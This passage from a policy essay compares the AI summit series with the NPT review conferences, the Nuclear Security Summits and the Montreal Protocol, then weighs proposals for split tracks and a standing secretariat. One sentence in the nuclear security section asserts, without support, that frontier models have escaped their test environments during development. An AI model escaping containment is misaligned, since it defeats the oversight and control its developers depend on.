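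The treaty's broad scope has given the parties more to disagree about. The nuclear powers have not disarmed, which many other states regard as a broken promise. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty's review conferences also try to adopt their final documents by consensus, and the last three have failed to do so.

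The most recent of them ended on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks among diplomats from 130 states. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important obstacle was a sentence in the eight-page draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on a reference to Iran, and Iran refused to accept one. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the draft forward because he saw there was no consensus, so no state had to block it formally. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on the Middle East.

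Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. This is sensible advice but weak support for a narrow agenda. Iran's nuclear programme is a non-proliferation issue, so it would probably have come up even if the treaty had covered nothing else. The consensus rule seems to have done more damage than the breadth of the treaty's original bargain. The parties could also tolerate a failed conference because the treaty still bound them afterwards, whereas participants in the next AI summit would have no treaty to fall back on if they failed to agree on a declaration.

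The comparison with AI is weak mainly because the restrictions would apply to different parties. The nuclear powers already had the weapons and mostly wanted others not to get them, so they offered technology in return. Limits on frontier AI would fall first on companies in the United States and China, and neither country needs to be offered technology it already sells. A similar bargain would make more sense for stopping the spread of dangerous models, where other countries could agree to safeguards in exchange for access. Verification is also easier with nuclear material, because inspectors can measure and seal it, whereas a thief can copy a model without removing it.

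### The Nuclear Security Summits: results within a small circle

Unlike the NPT, the four Nuclear Security Summits had one main aim, to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* records that 47 national delegations attended the first, in Washington in April 2010, and that heads of state or government led 38 of them. The later summits were in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

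The nuclear security summits produced unusually concrete results. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) counts more than 260 national commitments at the first three and claims that countries had carried out over three-quarters of them. Governments removed highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, or diluted the uranium so that it was no longer usable in weapons. The material would have been enough for more than 150 nuclear weapons. These are the host's own figures, but Malin and Roth (2016), in *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, also credit the summits with significant progress, pointing out that they gave leaders a place to announce new commitments and hold one another accountable for old ones.

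Without waiting for everyone to agree, each leader could bring a promise for their own country, and groups of willing countries could sign joint commitments known as "gift baskets". Leaders' personal representatives prepared the promises beforehand. A leader who came with nothing to announce would have stood out, so officials had a deadline.

The narrow scope also left out most weapons-usable nuclear material. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* notes that 83% of this material was in military hands, and that the summits did little about it beyond a short statement. When the organisation proposed that countries describe how they were protecting these stocks, several refused to sign even that proposal. The military share was higher still for highly enriched uranium. The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Overlooks 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready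 Uranium* (2016) cites a US government estimate that only 2 to 3% of it was civilian.

In The Nation's *The Threat of Nuclear Weapons Is Greater Today*, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair called the summits' name "basically a misnomer". He was more worried that someone would launch a missile by mistake or without authority. Supporters of the summits could reply, perhaps rightly, that leaders would have achieved nothing if they had tried to discuss military stockpiles. But a subject can be manageable because the most powerful states have removed the issues on which they would have to concede most.

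The guest list also had a drawback, because it left out most countries. *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (Matchett, 2018) quotes the former American official Gary Samore, who explains that Washington wanted to focus "on the countries that really count". American policymakers also feared that a larger meeting would attract spoilers and unrelated topics, the same worries that supporters of narrow AI summits have. The summits eventually included about 53 countries.

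The excluded countries resented this. Participants brought three of their main joint commitments to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) so that others could join, but by 2018 only one had gained any signatures from outside the summits. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, said that diplomats there could not mention the summits without an uninvited delegation objecting. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* adds that excluded states refused to build on the summits' conclusions at a wider ministerial meeting in December 2016.

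Matchett reports an American official's estimate that only about ten more states would have come if the invitation had been open. Because the most valuable promises did not require consensus, those states could hardly have stopped the others from making them. This is a strong argument against treating a narrow agenda and a short guest list as the same thing. The organisers could have kept the same subject and invited anyone willing to make a commitment on it.

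AI governance has no close equivalent to the nuclear summits' easiest success. Many research reactors could switch to uranium unsuitable for weapons, so a government could give up its dangerous fuel and lose little. A company that gave up its most capable model would lose its main product. One American president backed the nuclear summits throughout, while the AI series has changed hosts every time. The nuclear summits ignored military stocks, but those stocks stayed under guard, whereas frontier models have escaped their test environments during development.

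### The Montreal Protocol: a narrow subject with money attached

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Velasco and colleagues cite it in favour of a focused series of AI meetings, because they believe the protocol's clearly defined scope contributed to its success. The original text covered a short list of substances, and countries could measure how many tonnes they produced and used.

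The narrow subject was not enough to bring in developing countries such as India and China, which wanted help paying for replacements. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund for this, and both countries then joined. Every UN member state is now a party. In terms of the invented example, the parties turned a loss for developing countries into a gain by adding only the one issue they needed.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports 10,584 approved projects in 144 developing countries by June 2026. The three-year budgets the fund lists for 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion. Its costs have grown as its work has expanded, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives an estimated need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, compared with a budget of $965 million for the previous three years. Still, the money pays developing countries to comply with the treaty.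 A general fund for AI skills and processors would be much less closely tied to safety.

Once the treaty was working, the parties widened its scope. Many manufacturers had replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In Kigali in 2016, the parties agreed to reduce HFCs too. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), nearly all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The treaty already had the experts, fund and reporting system needed for this work.

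The treaty was also designed to change. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes its flexibility in responding to new information as perhaps its greatest strength. The same approach would suit AI, since an AI treaty could set a procedure for updating its list of dangerous capabilities instead of trying to get the list right at the start.

The comparison is weakest on industry. Sunstein (2011) attributes much of the protocol's success to the American government, which pushed hard for it, and to American companies that led the development of substitutes. Those companies could sell a replacement for the chemicals they gave up, but AI developers have no obvious substitute for a more capable model. The American government also currently opposes global rules. The Montreal Protocol had a measurable target from the beginning, while governments have yet to agree on what level of AI capability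 is too dangerous.

The Montreal Protocol also shows why a meeting should not be judged by how many countries sign its agreement. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and argues that the easy way to get countries to join a treaty and comply with it is to ask very little of them. The Montreal Protocol won nearly universal support even though it required countries to stop making valuable products, whereas the AI declarations have had fewer supporters and required almost nothing.

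### Splitting the summits into tracks

Velasco and colleagues have proposed the most developed plan for the AI summits, which has two tracks. A core group would work on advanced AI, and a wider group would discuss public benefits. A committee of core members would set the agenda for advanced AI several years ahead, while the host would choose the subjects for the wider track. Velasco and colleagues also advise focusing political declarations on advanced AI.

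The memo suggests a core group of 15 countries and the European Union. The group includes the United States, China and India, but no country in Africa or Latin America, not even Kenya, which belongs to the network of testing institutes. The memo also proposes reviewing the membership criteria periodically. Judging by the Nuclear Security Summits, the excluded states would probably be slow to adopt whatever the core group agreed.

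The tracks would also separate the issues that together made a deal possible in the invented example. The leading AI state and the middle power could adopt the testing rules in the core group and gain 2 and 3. The developing state would lose 1, and it could ask for the capacity fund only in the wider track, where the other two would have no reason to pay. That outcome might be worth accepting if an agreement on testing were urgent enough. A fairer version would have the core group finance the fund as part of its agreement, and open both the agreement and the fund to any country willing to accept the rules.

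Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading AI state and another country host each summit together. The two would have to agree on the agenda before inviting anyone else, which would give the second country influence when adding a subject is easiest. The Seoul summit worked roughly this way, although both hosts were rich countries. Velasco and colleagues warn that disagreements between co-hosts could stall preparations.

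### A staff to remember what governments promised

A secretariat would address a different weakness, which is that each new host can ignore the previous summit. Velasco and colleagues considered leaving everything to the hosts, creating a permanent independent office, or keeping a small core staff from one summit to the next to work alongside the host's team. They preferred the small staff. An independent office would provide the most continuity, but governments would have to negotiate its powers and funding, and might disagree about where to put it. The OECD has the expertise, for example, but China is not a member.

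They also proposed that the previous, current and next hosts coordinate, and that ministers and technical experts meet between summits to check on progress. The hosts have since begun to coordinate informally. Under the proposal, each host would still be in charge of its own summit's results, so a government in France's position in 2025 could keep its five themes and its statement. But leaving the Seoul commitments out of the programme would be harder if a permanent staff had already collected the companies' reports and sent them to every delegation.
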